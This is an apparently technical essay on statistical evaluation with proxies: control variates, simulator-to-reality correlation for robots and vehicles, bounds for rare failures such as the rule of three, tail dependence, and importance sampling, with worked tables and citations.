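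The theorem covers unbiased estimates that use only the labelled answers and the judge's verdicts, so outside knowledge about the judge could allow a better estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, which chooses the values that best explain the data within set limits. These limits add information if an evaluator has good reason to believe them. But if they are wrong, the estimate would be biased, and there may be too few labelled answers to reveal the error.

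### Why distances gain more than pass-or-fail trials

The table below lists the main results in order of variance removed. An asterisk marks values calculated here from the published correlation, using the formula for a tuned coefficient.

| Study | Real outcome | Proxy | $n$ | $N$ | Correlation | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Distance to nearest vehicle, intersections | Reconstructed scene | 138 | 781 | 0.995 | 83% |
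| Luo and colleagues | Distance from lane centre, curvy roads | Reconstructed scene | 75 | 423 | above 0.9 | 74% |
| Badithela and colleagues | Robot arm's score, average of five trials | Simulated score | 60 | 700 | 0.72 | 48%* |
| Luo and colleagues | Closed-loop path error | Open-loop path error | 715 | 1,669 | 0.79 | 44%* |
| X4Val | Closed-loop drift of a new policy | Trained predictor | 200 | 257 | 0.83 | 38% |
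| Zhou and colleagues | Human preference, Chatbot Arena | Skywork-8B, trained further | 100 or more | treated as unlimited | 0.50 | 25% |
| Luo and colleagues | Closed-loop near-collision, yes or no | Open-loop near-collision | 565 | 1,320 | 0.43 | 13%* |
| Zhou and colleagues | Human preference, Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 | 100 or more | treated as unlimited | 0.35 | 12% |
| Luo and colleagues | Velocity error of a four-legged robot | Trained predictor | 150, plus 50 for training | 400 | 0.62 | 6% |
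| Xu and Sun | Human preference for GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 | 100 to 500 | rest of 5,360 | 0.18 | 3%* |

SureSim's guaranteed intervals turned the robot arm's 48% into a saving of a little over 25% of the real trials.

The distances measured on real roads gained the most, probably because the recorded scene determines much of the result. Each simulation starts with every vehicle where it really was and runs for only eight seconds, so a car that starts close behind a truck will usually still be near it at the end, both in the simulator and on the road. The distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections had a standard deviation of about 12 between events, while the published correlation implies a typical simulation error of only 1 to 2 in the same units, which hardly matters to an average over such different scenes.

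A continuous measurement isn't enough by itself to save much real testing. The four-legged robot's relative velocity error, for example, averaged 0.48 and varied little between trials, with a standard deviation of 0.064. Much of that variation may have been chance, which no simulator can predict.

Turning a measurement into pass or fail discards information. Suppose the real and simulated distances follow a joint normal distribution, and the evaluator counts a test as a failure if the distance is below its median. If the distances have correlation $r$, the verdicts have correlation $(2/\pi)\arcsin r$. A correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.71, and the share of variance that the correction can remove falls from 81% to 51%. A correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.49, and the share falls from 49% to 24%. In scenes near the threshold, even small simulation errors can reverse the verdict. An evaluator who cares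 about the average distance should therefore correct the distances rather than a pass rate derived from them.

The results of pass-or-fail trials also depend more on chance, which lowers the maximum possible $\rho^2$. Suppose the failure probabilities of different tables are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even a proxy that gave each table's exact probability would have a $\rho^2$ of only one third with the result of a single trial. Human preferences have the same problem, because two people may disagree about the same pair of answers.

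Averaging several trials on each table raises the correlation, which helps to explain the high value for the robot arm. With five trials per table, the same perfect proxy would have a $\rho^2$ of 0.71 instead of 0.33. But averaging doesn't make the robot's trials more informative. With this proxy, 200 trials would give a corrected estimate with the same variance whether they were spread over 200 tables or 40. The percentage reduction is larger with 40 tables only because the real-only estimate has a much higher variance. With an imperfect proxy, using 200 tables would give the better corrected estimate.

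## Why the correction weakens for rare failures

Suppose the table-clearing robot improves until it fails on one table in 1,000 instead of three in ten. In the simulator from the 200-pair example, the robot still fails on two thirds of the tables where the real one fails, and on 7% of those where the real one succeeds. The correction removed 40% of the variance at the old failure rate, but it removes only about 0.5% at the new one, however many simulated runs the evaluator adds.

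### How the gain depends on the failure rate

A simulated failure works like an alarm, and two rates describe how good the alarm is. *Recall*, $\tau$, is the share of real failures that the proxy flags. The *false-alarm rate*, $\phi$, is the share of real successes that it flags. Together with the real failure rate $\theta$, they determine the *alarm rate* $\gamma$, the share of all scenarios that the proxy flags:

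$$\gamma = \theta\tau + (1-\theta)\phi$$

The covariance of $Y$ and $G$ is the probability that both robots fail, $\theta\tau$, minus the product of the two failure rates, $\theta\gamma$. Substituting for $\gamma$ gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G) = \theta\tau - \theta\gamma = \theta(1-\theta)(\tau-\phi)$$

Squaring this and dividing by the two variances, $\theta(1-\theta)$ and $\gamma(1-\gamma)$, gives the share of variance that the correction can remove:

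$$\rho^2 = \frac{(\tau-\phi)^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}$$

Iyanda and Arief prove this for any pass-or-fail predictor. In the 200 pairs, recall is 40/60, the false-alarm rate is 10/140 and the alarm rate is 0.25, so the formula again gives 0.40. The table below assumes unlimited simulation and lowers the real failure rate while holding recall and the false-alarm rate fixed.

| Real failure rate | Share of alarms that are real failures | Variance removed, tuned | 200 pairs are worth | Variance under plain correction |
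|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 40% | 332 real tests | 0.7 times real-only |
| 10% | 51% | 28% | 278 | 1.1 times |
| 1% | 9% | 5% | 210 | 7 times |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 201 | 67 times |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.05% | 200 | 660 times |

Among 10,000 tables at a failure rate of 0.1%, the real robot fails on 10. The simulated robot fails on about 7 of those and on about 714 others, which are false alarms. If the paired tests happen to contain a few more simulated failures than usual, nearly all of the extra ones will be false alarms, so the evaluator can infer almost nothing about whether the sample also contains too many real failures. The regression slope falls from 0.67 to 0.009, so a tuned estimate gives the simulator almost no weight. Plain residual correction adds the noise from the false alarms to the estimate, so 200 pairs give only about as much precision as three real tests.

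Agreement between the simulator and reality nevertheless rises, from 85% at the old failure rate to 93% at the new one, because simulated and real results usually match when nearly all tests succeed.

### Why precision decides the matter

The second column of the table is the proxy's *precision*, $\pi$, the share of its alarms that are real failures. It equals $\theta\tau/\gamma$, and putting it into the formula gives

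$$\rho^2 = \tau\pi\left(1-\frac{\phi}{\tau}\right)^2\frac{1-\theta}{1-\gamma}$$

Now let failures become rarer while precision stays above some fixed level. Alarms must then become rarer too, so $\gamma$ and $\phi$ both go to zero, and $\phi$ becomes negligible next to $\tau$. Every factor except the first two approaches 1, leaving

$$\rho^2 \to \text{recall} \times \text{precision}$$

Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, reached the same limit from a different problem, detecting objects in photographs. The number of places in a photograph where there is no object is practically unlimited. As more of these empty places are counted, the correlation between the software's detections and the truth approaches the square root of precision times recall. In a later revision, Crall added a computer-checked proof and acknowledged that ecologists had noticed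 the relationship earlier when comparing where two species occur.

Adding empty places leaves Crall's count of false alarms unchanged. This corresponds to a robot whose failures become rare because it meets many more easy tables, and the simulated robot succeeds on all of them too. If the simulated robot instead fails on 7% of the new tables as well, precision falls sharply, as in the table above. The effect of rarity therefore depends on whether the simulated robot also succeeds on the easy cases.

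To keep its original precision of 80% at a failure rate of 0.1%, the example simulator would have to give false alarms on only about one in 6,000 real successes, down from one in 14. It would then remove 53% of the variance, more than it did when failures were common. Iyanda and Arief point out that a predictor can get high recall by raising the alarm every day, but precision has to be learned. They add that forecasters who tune their models for overall accuracy aren't tuning for the quantity that matters here.

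This conflicts with the goals of safety testing. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, observe that a simulated crash that would never happen on the road may be tolerable, whereas a hazard the simulator misses could be catastrophic. A team building a driving simulator to find hazards will therefore accept many false alarms. That simulator may be worthless as a control variate for a rare crash, even if it is excellent at finding hazards.

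### A constant factor against a growing problem

Even a proxy that keeps its precision only multiplies the variance by a constant. The standard error as a share of the true failure rate is

$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{\theta} = \sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho^2)(1-\theta)}{n\theta}}$$

which still grows as $1/\sqrt{n\theta}$ when failures become rarer. Here $n\theta$ is the expected number of real failures in the paired tests. With 200 tests and a failure rate of 0.1%, the relative error is 224% without a proxy. A proxy with a $\rho^2$ of 0.6, which would be remarkably good for such a rare event, lowers it to 141%. Neither number is any use to somebody who has to decide whether the robot is safe.

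Iyanda and Arief calculate that, without a proxy, estimating a failure rate $\theta$ to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence takes about $400/\theta$ tests. That is roughly 400,000 tests at a failure rate of one in 1,000 and 400 million at one in a million. A proxy with a $\rho^2$ of 0.6 reduces the 400 million to about 150 million. Reducing it to 400,000 would take a $\rho^2$ of 0.999, and a pass-or-fail proxy would need recall and precision of about 99.95% each to reach that.

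When failures are rare, the evaluator usually sees none, rather than a few that give a noisy estimate. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, a paper on making decisions under extreme risks, note that for a tiny probability $\theta$ the ordinary sample average will more likely than not be exactly zero. They turn to methods such as importance sampling, which can reduce the variance to roughly the order of $\theta^2$ instead of $\theta$. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, describe two separate uses of a low-fidelity model, as a control variate and as a way to find the regions where rare failures occur, so that the high-fidelity runs can go there.

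### When no real test fails

With a failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 74% chance that 300 paired tests will include no real failure. Every $Y$ is then zero, so its covariance with $G$ is zero, and so are the tuned coefficient $\beta$ and the estimate. The residual $Y - \beta G$ is also zero in every test, which makes the calculated standard error zero. Standard software would report a failure rate of 0% with an interval from 0% to 0%, and the bootstrap would give the same result.

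Plain correction avoids this problem but can produce a negative estimate. Suppose the simulated robot fails on 24 of the 300 paired tables (8%) and on 7.2% of the simulation-only ones, while the real robot fails on none. The estimate is then $7.2 - 8 + 0 = -0.8\%$. It is negative because the rate of false alarms in simulation differed by chance between the two sets of tables.

What 300 failure-free tests do support is an upper limit. If the true rate were $\theta$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests would be $(1-\theta)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $\theta$ gives

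$$\theta_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For $n = 300$ the limit is 1%. The evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the robot fails on fewer than one table in 100, which is ten times the true rate in this example.

This is the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, but warns that a count of zero doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to robot tests, where a failure can be missed if nobody is watching closely.

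To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator would need 3,000 tests without a failure. Showing that it is below one in a million would take 3 million. Planning for exactly that many tests is optimistic, because even a robot with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, would get through 3,000 tests without a failure only 22% of the time.

**What more simulation can't fix.** It seems that thousands of simulated runs ought to tighten this limit, and splitting the failure rate into two parts shows why they don't:

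$$\theta = \gamma\,\pi + (1-\gamma)\,m$$

The first part comes from scenarios that the simulator flags, and the second from scenarios it doesn't. Here $m$ is the real failure rate among the unflagged scenarios. Simulation can determine $\gamma$ to any desired precision, but only real tests on unflagged scenarios provide evidence about $m$.

In the example, about 278 of the 300 paired tables are unflagged. With no failures among them, the 95% limit on $m$ is 3/278, or 1.08%. Unflagged tables make up 92.8% of the target distribution, so missed failures could contribute up to $0.928 \times 1.08\% = 1.0\%$ to the overall rate. In general, the number of unflagged tests is about $n(1-\gamma)$, and

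$$(1-\gamma)\cdot\frac{3}{n(1-\gamma)} = \frac{3}{n}$$

When the $n$ real tests are a random sample, failures that the simulator misses can be as common as 3 in $n$. This figure doesn't depend on how often the simulator raises an alarm, and it is the same whether the evaluator runs 10,000 simulations or 10 billion.

The evaluator could get a lower limit by assuming that the simulator catches, say, 90% of real failures, but checking that assumption requires real failures, and so far there haven't been any. Establishing 90% recall with 95% confidence would take at least 29 real failures, all of them flagged by the simulator. At a failure rate of 0.1%, finding 29 failures by random testing would take about 29,000 real tests. Precision is much easier to measure, because the evaluator can run real tests on flagged scenarios.

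Zhao and colleagues describe how this can lead a team to trust a bad simulator. They propose certifying a driving simulator by checking that its estimated failure rate is close to the rate from real drives. In their illustration, 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones are too far apart for their chosen tolerance, but an improved simulator with 58 in 2,000 passes. When failures are rare, though, the real sample will usually contain none. A simulator that can't reproduce those failures will also show none, so the two estimates will agree. Zhao and colleagues therefore conclude that passing the check can't prove that a simulator is faithful. An evaluator also needs evidence about its physical models and how carefully its developers built it.

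Their example also shows how a large simulation can create false confidence. After the simulator passes, they run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get an interval of about 2.7% to 3.0% for the simulator's own near-miss rate. That interval doesn't include the 3.4% from the real drives.

### Stricter alarms and the normal distribution

Many simulators produce a measurement, such as a distance or an electrical load, and the evaluator chooses the level at which it counts as a failure. Raising that level cuts false alarms, which can protect precision, but it also lowers recall. For one very common kind of data, it lowers both precision and recall.

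Suppose the real and simulated measurements are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, and the evaluator sets the alarm so that the number of scenarios it flags equals the number that really fail. Recall and precision are then equal.

| Real failure rate | Recall and precision | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 51% |
| 10% | 69% | 43% |
| 1% | 54% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 19% |
| One in a million | 26% | 7% |

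This decline comes from the shape of the normal distribution. When the real measurement is 3 standard deviations above its mean, the simulated one averages only 2.7 above its own. Values above 2.7 are about 2.6 times as common as values above 3. When the real measurement is 5 standard deviations out, the simulated one averages 4.5, and values above 4.5 are 12 times as common as values above 5. As failures become more extreme, an alarm threshold low enough to catch a typical failure therefore produces more false alarms per real failure, and raising it enough to avoid them means missing most of the failures.

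Iyanda and Arief prove that for any correlation below 1, $\rho^2$ goes to zero as failures become rarer, even with the best choice of alarm level. The decline can be slow if the simulator is extremely good. At a correlation of 0.98, the best $\rho^2$ falls from 0.54 at a failure rate of one in 1,000 to 0.38 at one in a million. That simulator would remove 96% of the variance of an average distance, far more than an evaluator can expect it to remove for rare collisions.

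Statisticians call this property *tail independence*. Malevergne and Sornette (2002) define a coefficient for it in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, a study of how individual shares fall when the whole stock market falls. The coefficient is the probability that one quantity exceeds an extreme level given that the other exceeds its own equally rare level, in the limit as the levels become more extreme. For jointly normal quantities, it is zero. They caution that a zero coefficient doesn't make extreme events independent at any particular level. In the table, the simulator still flags 26% of one-in-a-million failures, when chance alone would flag one in a million, but this overlap is too small for the correction to help much.

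Similarly, some financial options have pass-or-fail outcomes: they pay a fixed sum if a price ends up beyond a set level and nothing otherwise. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) finds that closely correlated control variates are often unavailable for such options unless somebody designs one specially. It also finds that without one, the gain is marginal and the control variate method is much less attractive for rare events.

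### Iyanda and Arief's outage experiments

The most direct experimental evidence on rare failures comes from a study by Iyanda and Arief of how often charging electric cars would overload a *feeder*, the line that distributes power to part of a city. Their full test is one simulated day, and their proxies predict an overload from information available beforehand: the temperature, the load forecast and whether there is a storm. In their simulator, the load rises with the forecast and with temperature, faster in hot weather. Storms sometimes raise it further, and it includes noise that no proxy has as an input. They set the feeder's limit so that the true overload rate was exactly one day in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or a million.

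The table gives the share of variance that each proxy removed as overloads became rarer.

| Proxy | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast above a threshold (normally distributed) | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature above a threshold | 27% | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| Linear model | 40% | 41% | 43% | 40% |
| Decision trees, trained on extreme days | 64% | 63% | 62% | 60% |
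| Decision trees, trained on ordinary days | 34% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| True overload probability given the inputs | 65% | 64% | 64% | 63% |

The forecast has a correlation of 0.61 with the load, yet it removes almost none of the variance even at a failure rate of one day in 1,000. Iyanda and Arief attribute this to tail independence, which is probably only part of the reason. If the load had also been normal, a proxy with that correlation would still have removed about 1% of the variance at that rate, roughly ten times what they found. In their simulator, the load depends on the square of heat, so the most extreme loads come mainly from very hot days and the forecast matters less as failures become rarer. The temperature threshold is a cruder rule than many forecasters would accept, but it remains useful because it tracks the heat that causes these extremes.

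The two rows for decision trees use the same method and the same number of training days, 10,000. A training set drawn from ordinary weather would contain about 10 overloads at the first failure rate, one at the second and probably none at the others. Trees also can't extrapolate, so for any day hotter than those in the training set, they predict much the same load as for the hottest day in it. Iyanda and Arief therefore trained the successful version on days that were on average 2 standard deviations hotter than normal, with forecasts 1 standard deviation higher. This training set included hundreds of overloads even at a failure rate of one in a million. Their simulator reports the load as well as whether there was an overload, so they could use the same training set for all four failure rates. The unrealistic mix of days doesn't bias the estimate, because the correction uses separate pairs.

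Iyanda and Arief repeated each evaluation between 60 and 400 times, each time with enough simulated days to expect about 20 overloads. The trees reduced the typical error from 21–24% of the true rate to about 13–14%, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate in 92–98% of repetitions. The evaluation at a rate of one in a million had only 60 repetitions, so its coverage is uncertain by several percentage points. With only about two observed overloads, the coefficient depended on a handful of days, so the correction could increase the variance, and the intervals contained the true rate too rarely.

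The method needs about 20 real failures, which largely rules it out for rare failures of physical systems. If a system fails once in 1,000 tests, the evaluator would need about 20,000 real tests to expect that many failures. With 200 real tests, the evaluator can expect 20 failures only if the system fails at least 10% of the time, and a rate that high measures average performance rather than rare failures.

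The paper's case study seems to run into this problem. It covers 11 feeders in the Indonesian city of Surabaya, where planners have to give each feeder enough spare capacity that it overloads on no more than one day in ten years, or $2.7\times10^{-4}$ per day. An earlier study had assumed that loads follow a normal distribution. Iyanda and Arief matched their simulator to each feeder's reported reliability, about 98%, so it agreed with the normal model at present capacity and differed only in the tail. Under their simulator, every feeder overloads at three to seven times the permitted rate when its capacity is set using the normal model.

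They then compared ways of choosing the capacity from 10,000 simulated days per feeder:

| Method | Feeders above the permitted rate |
|---|---|
| Simulation alone, best estimate | 46% |
| With the tree-based correction, best estimate | 49% |
| Simulation alone, 95% upper limit | 24% |
| With the tree-based correction, 95% upper limit | 15% |

By this measure, most of the difference came from using an upper limit instead of a best estimate, and the correction alone made none. But if the limits held 95% of the time, only about 5% of feeders should have ended up above the permitted rate. At the permitted rate, 10,000 days contain fewer than three overloads on average, close to the level where Iyanda and Arief found their intervals unreliable. By the rule of three, even 10,000 days without an overload would give an upper limit of $3.0\times10^{-4}$, slightly above the permitted rate. This evidence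 therefore could not have justified approving any capacity using an exact limit calculated without assumptions about the shape of the tail.

A more basic limitation for robots and vehicles is that the test the proxies predict is itself a synthetic simulator, and the proxies had access to the variables that drive it. Nobody compared the predictions with real outages, and the paper acknowledges that it assumes the shape of the tail in Surabaya. The experiments therefore test whether a proxy can predict a simulator's behavior in its tail, which leaves open whether a simulator is accurate in the tail of real failures, where unmodelled physics is likely to matter most.

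### When a shared cause keeps the proxy useful

A good reply to the result about normal distributions is that real and simulated failures may have the same physical cause, in which case they should keep occurring together however extreme the conditions become. Iyanda and Arief make this argument for power grids. Predictors that use data on heat waves, storms and bad forecasts stay informative if those factors drive the extreme loads, but no predictor based on the same inputs can help if the cause is unrecorded noise.

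Malevergne and Sornette's mathematics supports the reply, with a condition. They model one quantity as a multiple $b$ of a common factor plus independent noise. If the factor is normal, the coefficient of tail dependence is zero whatever the noise looks like. If the factor has a *power-law* tail, in which very large values are much more common than under a normal distribution, the coefficient is generally positive. When the factor and the noise both follow Student's distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, and the noise is $s$ times as spread out as the factor, it is

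$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + (s/b)^{\nu}}$$

With $\nu = 3$ and $s = b$, this gives one half. If a proxy measured the factor and its alarm were as rare as the failures, its recall and precision would both approach 50% as failures became rarer, and the share of variance it removed would approach 25%. The correlation between the two quantities is about 0.71. If they were jointly normal with the same correlation, the share removed would fall to zero. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* summarises the condition as requiring that the shared factor fluctuate wildly enough and that the noise not have a fatter tail than the factor.

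For a robot arm, the factor might be object weight. The simulator will remain useful if a few objects are far heavier than the rest and both the real and simulated arms drop them. But if the real arm's rare failures come from a worn cable that the simulator lacks, the noise has a fatter tail than the factor, and the simulator will mostly predict failures on tables where the real arm succeeds.

In special cases, a control variate can become more effective as failures become rarer. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes a method that starts from a known mathematical model, finds the most likely way for the rare event to happen, and approximates the boundary between failure and success near that point with a simple curve. The approximate event serves as the control variate, and its mean has an exact formula. When the method also draws its samples near that point, the correction cancels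 the leading part of the variance because the proxy is accurate where the failures occur. The method requires an explicit model of the failure boundary, which an evaluator of a physical robot rarely has.

Evaluators therefore need to show, for each system, that simulated and real failures share a cause. A high correlation over ordinary tests doesn't show this. The best evidence would come from collecting real failures, from deliberately difficult tests, incident records or earlier versions of the system, and recreating those scenarios in simulation. The share that the simulator flags estimates its recall, provided that the collection resembles the failures that matter and nobody used it to tune the simulator. Real tests on a random sample of flagged scenarios from the target distribution would estimate its precision.

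The evaluator can also look at less extreme events if the real tests record a measurement instead of only pass or fail. A driving team could check how many of the closest 10%, 1% and 0.1% of real encounters with other vehicles are also among the simulator's closest 10%, 1% and 0.1%. If the overlap falls from 69% to 54% to 44%, it follows the normal pattern, and the team should expect little help from the simulator with collisions. If the overlap levels off, a shared cause is more plausible.

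Malevergne and Sornette did something similar with American share prices. They estimated each share's tail dependence from a large part of the daily data, then compared it with how often the share fell heavily on the market's ten worst days, which they had left out of the estimation. The two agreed well overall, although the October 1987 crash appeared to be an outlier.

Such a check needs a lot of data. With 1,000 paired drives, only 10 are in the closest 1%, and the overlap among them has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the team couldn't tell 69% from 54%. Ten thousand drives would reduce the standard error to about 5 points. Even if the overlap has levelled off at one drive in 1,000, it can still drop at one in a million if the rarest failures have a cause that the milder ones don't share.

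## Directing real tests towards rare failures

A proxy that mostly raises false alarms is nearly useless as a control variate, but it can still show where failures are concentrated. If the simulated robot fails on 2% of tables, and those include most of the tables where the real robot would fail, the evaluator learns more by running a large share of the real tests on that 2%. The results then need reweighting, because those tables make up a far larger share of the tests than of the target distribution.

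### Testing flagged scenarios more often

Suppose the real robot fails in 0.1% of scenarios, and the evaluator can run 10,000 real tests. The simulator flags 2% of scenarios, and those scenarios include 80% of the failures. Out of every 100,000 scenarios, the simulator flags 2,000, and the robot fails in 80 of them. The robot also fails in 20 of the other 98,000. The failure rate is therefore 4% among flagged scenarios and about 0.02% among the rest.

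If the evaluator picks the 10,000 tests at random, only about 200 will be flagged scenarios. The evaluator can expect ten failures in all, so the standard error is 32% of the true rate. Using the simulator as a control variate removes only 3.1% of the variance, because 96% of its alarms are false.

The alternative is to simulate a large random set of scenarios first, divide them into flagged and unflagged, and run real tests on a random selection from each group. With $\gamma$ again standing for the share of flagged scenarios, the estimate is

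$$\hat\theta = \gamma\,\bar Y_{\text{flagged}} + (1-\gamma)\,\bar Y_{\text{unflagged}}$$

This is stratification by whether the proxy flags a scenario, instead of by weather. The variance is again lowest when the number of tests in each group is proportional to the group's share times its standard deviation. That product is $0.02 \times 0.196 = 0.0039$ for the flagged scenarios and $0.98 \times 0.0143 = 0.0140$ for the others, so about 2,190 of the 10,000 tests should go to flagged scenarios. The evaluator can then expect about 88 failures in that group, compared with 8 under random testing. The variance falls by 68%, and the standard error falls to 18% of the true rate. Random testing would need about 31,000 tests to match this precision.

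With 100,000 simulated runs, the standard error of $\gamma$ is about 2% of its value, which hardly matters here.

The next table keeps the failure rate at 0.1% and the share of flagged scenarios at 2%, and varies the simulator's recall.

| Recall | Variance removed as a control variate | Variance removed by directing tests | Tests on flagged scenarios | Expected failures in the other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
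| 50% | 1.2% | 36% | 1,240 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 3.1% | 68% | 2,190 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 4.4% | 87% | 3,780 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 4.8% | 94% | 5,810 | 0.04 |

False alarms do much less harm when the proxy only decides where to test. Each one uses up a real test, but the test then shows the alarm was false. A simulator built to catch hazards is therefore far better suited to choosing tests than to correcting an average.

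The evaluator needs each group's failure rate to plan the best division of tests, but a rough guess is enough. An equal split would still remove 58% of the variance. If the simulator caught 40% of failures instead of the assumed 80%, the planned division would remove 21% of the variance, and if it caught none, the variance would be about 25% higher than with random testing.

### Failures that the proxy misses

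The unflagged scenarios contain a fifth of the failures but account for 78% of the remaining variance. The evaluator runs about 7,810 tests on them and can expect 1.6 failures, so the estimate depends heavily on whether zero, one or three failures occur.

A normal interval is unsafe here. There is a 20% chance that none of the unflagged tests fails. The estimate will then typically be about 0.08%, and the usual formula will give an interval from 0.064% to 0.096%, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%. The formula assumes that unflagged scenarios never fail because no failures were observed among them, but the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to about 0.04% in that group.

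An interval with guaranteed coverage loses most of the gain. Suppose the tests produce 88 failures among the flagged scenarios and 2 among the others, close to what the evaluator should expect. One simple method computes an exact upper limit for each group, allows each limit half of the 5% error rate, and adds the two contributions, which gives an upper limit of 0.19% on the overall failure rate. Ten failures in 10,000 random tests would give a limit of 0.17%. A method that treated the two groups jointly would give a lower limit than the simple method, but it would still have only two failures from which to estimate how much the simulator misses. Random testing would have run 9,800 tests on unflagged scenarios, more than the directed design does, so the evaluator has learned less about them.

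With a few hundred tests, the approach is better for finding failures than for measuring their rate. If the evaluator splits 200 tests in the same proportion, the chance of seeing at least one failure rises from 18% to about 84%, which could be very valuable to the engineers who have to fix the robot. But if the 156 unflagged tests all succeed, missed failures could still add up to 1.9 percentage points to the overall rate, whereas 200 random tests without a failure would have given an upper bound of 1.5% on the whole rate.

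### Importance sampling and its main danger

Dividing scenarios into two groups is a simple form of importance sampling. In the general form, the evaluator draws each scenario $x$ from a chosen distribution $q(x)$ instead of the target distribution $p(x)$, and computes

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

A failure in a scenario that the evaluator has made ten times as common counts as one tenth of a failure. In the example, a flagged failure has a weight of $0.02/0.219$, or 0.09, and an unflagged failure has a weight of $0.98/0.781$, or 1.25. The ideal distribution would produce only failures, in proportion to how often each kind occurs, and a single test would then give the exact failure rate, but constructing this distribution requires already knowing that rate.

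*Multifidelity importance sampling* uses a low-fidelity model to approximate that ideal. In the version that Chaudhuri and Willcox describe, the evaluator runs the low-fidelity model many times and collects the scenarios in which it predicts failure. The evaluator then fits a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to those scenarios and draws new ones from it to run on the high-fidelity model. Only the high-fidelity result determines whether a scenario counts as a failure, so a poor low-fidelity model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the new distribution can produce every possible failure scenario.

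An example in *Ensemble approximate control variate estimators* (Pham and Gorodetsky, 2021) shows how many tests a cheap model can save. Each scenario is a number drawn from a standard normal distribution. The expensive model fails when the number is above 3, which happens 0.135% of the time, and the cheap model fails when it is above 2.8. If the evaluator tests only scenarios where the cheap model fails, the expensive model fails in 53% of the tests. One hundred such tests estimate the expensive model's failure rate with a standard error of about 9% of the true rate. Random testing would need about 83,000 tests to match that.

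Now suppose the simulator errs in the other direction and predicts failure only above 3.2. Every scenario the evaluator draws from the simulated failures is then a real failure too. The estimate is 0.069%, about half the true rate, and the calculated standard error is zero because every real test ends in failure. More tests would not reveal the failures between 3 and 3.2, since the evaluator never draws a scenario from that range.

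To rule this out, Chaudhuri and Willcox require the new distribution to cover every scenario that can occur under the target distribution. Pham and Gorodetsky, when estimating a failure probability, require it to cover only the scenarios where the expensive model fails. They point out that a Gaussian mixture always meets this condition because its density is never zero. But a distribution can meet the condition and still almost never sample a whole class of failures.

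Suppose that, in the 10,000-test example, the evaluator puts 9,900 tests on flagged scenarios and 100 on the rest. The estimate is unbiased, but there is a 98% chance that the 100 tests include no failure, in which case the evaluator will report about 0.08% with a small standard error. In the other 2% of cases, a single failure adds almost one percentage point, roughly ten times the true rate. The estimate's variance is about 20 times that of random testing, although the variance calculated from the results will usually be small. Lam and Meesena call importance sampling and similar schemes "double-edged swords" because they can perform very poorly unless they are tuned to the problem. They also note that the right tuning changes with the design under study. A sampling distribution that suited one version of a robot's software may work poorly for the next.

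The standard protection is to draw a fixed share of the tests from the target distribution. If that share is one half, no scenario can have a weight above 2, and the variance for a rare failure can't be much more than twice that of random testing, even if the model used to choose the other tests is useless. The stratified example has similar protection because 78% of its tests go to unflagged scenarios.

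### Adding a control variate to directed tests

The evaluator can use the same proxy twice, first to choose the tests and then to correct the result. If $w$ is the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \overline{wY} - \beta\left(\overline{wG} - \gamma\right)$$

where the bars are averages over the directed tests. The weighted proxy average should equal $\gamma$, and any difference shows that the draw was unlucky. The correlation that matters is now between $wY$ and $wG$ under the new distribution. It can be much higher than the correlation in random tests, because the directed tests include far fewer of the easy scenarios where both models succeed.

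Pham and Gorodetsky tested this combination. Their estimator is called an "ensemble" because it divides the tests into batches and computes the coefficient from how the batch averages vary together. With the same amount of computation, it achieved up to 50% better variance reduction than multifidelity importance sampling alone. This comparison excluded the computation needed to build the sampling distribution, which was the same for both methods.

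In their normal example, the gain from the control variate fell to zero as the sampling distribution approached the cheap model's own failures. At that limit, every test has the same weighted proxy value, so there is no unlucky draw to correct. Likewise, once the evaluator in the stratified example has fixed the number of flagged tests, the flag can't also serve as a control variate. Only finer information, such as how badly the simulated robot failed, could improve the estimate further.

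A poor sampling distribution leaves more variance for the correction to remove, but the correction doesn't make up for the poor sampling. If the evaluator in that example draws from all scenarios above 1.6, the control variate removes about half of the variance, but the corrected estimate still has about 21 times the variance of the uncorrected estimate from scenarios above 2.8. It makes sense to improve the choice of tests before adding a correction.

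The other two examples simulated a beam and a plate under load, each with a slow fine-mesh model and a fast coarse-mesh model. The fine-mesh beam failed in 0.12% of cases and the coarse-mesh beam in 2.2%. The target in each example was a formula or a computer model, and the baseline estimates used at least 400,000 runs of it. The results therefore provide little evidence of how stable the coefficient would be with a few thousand physical tests.

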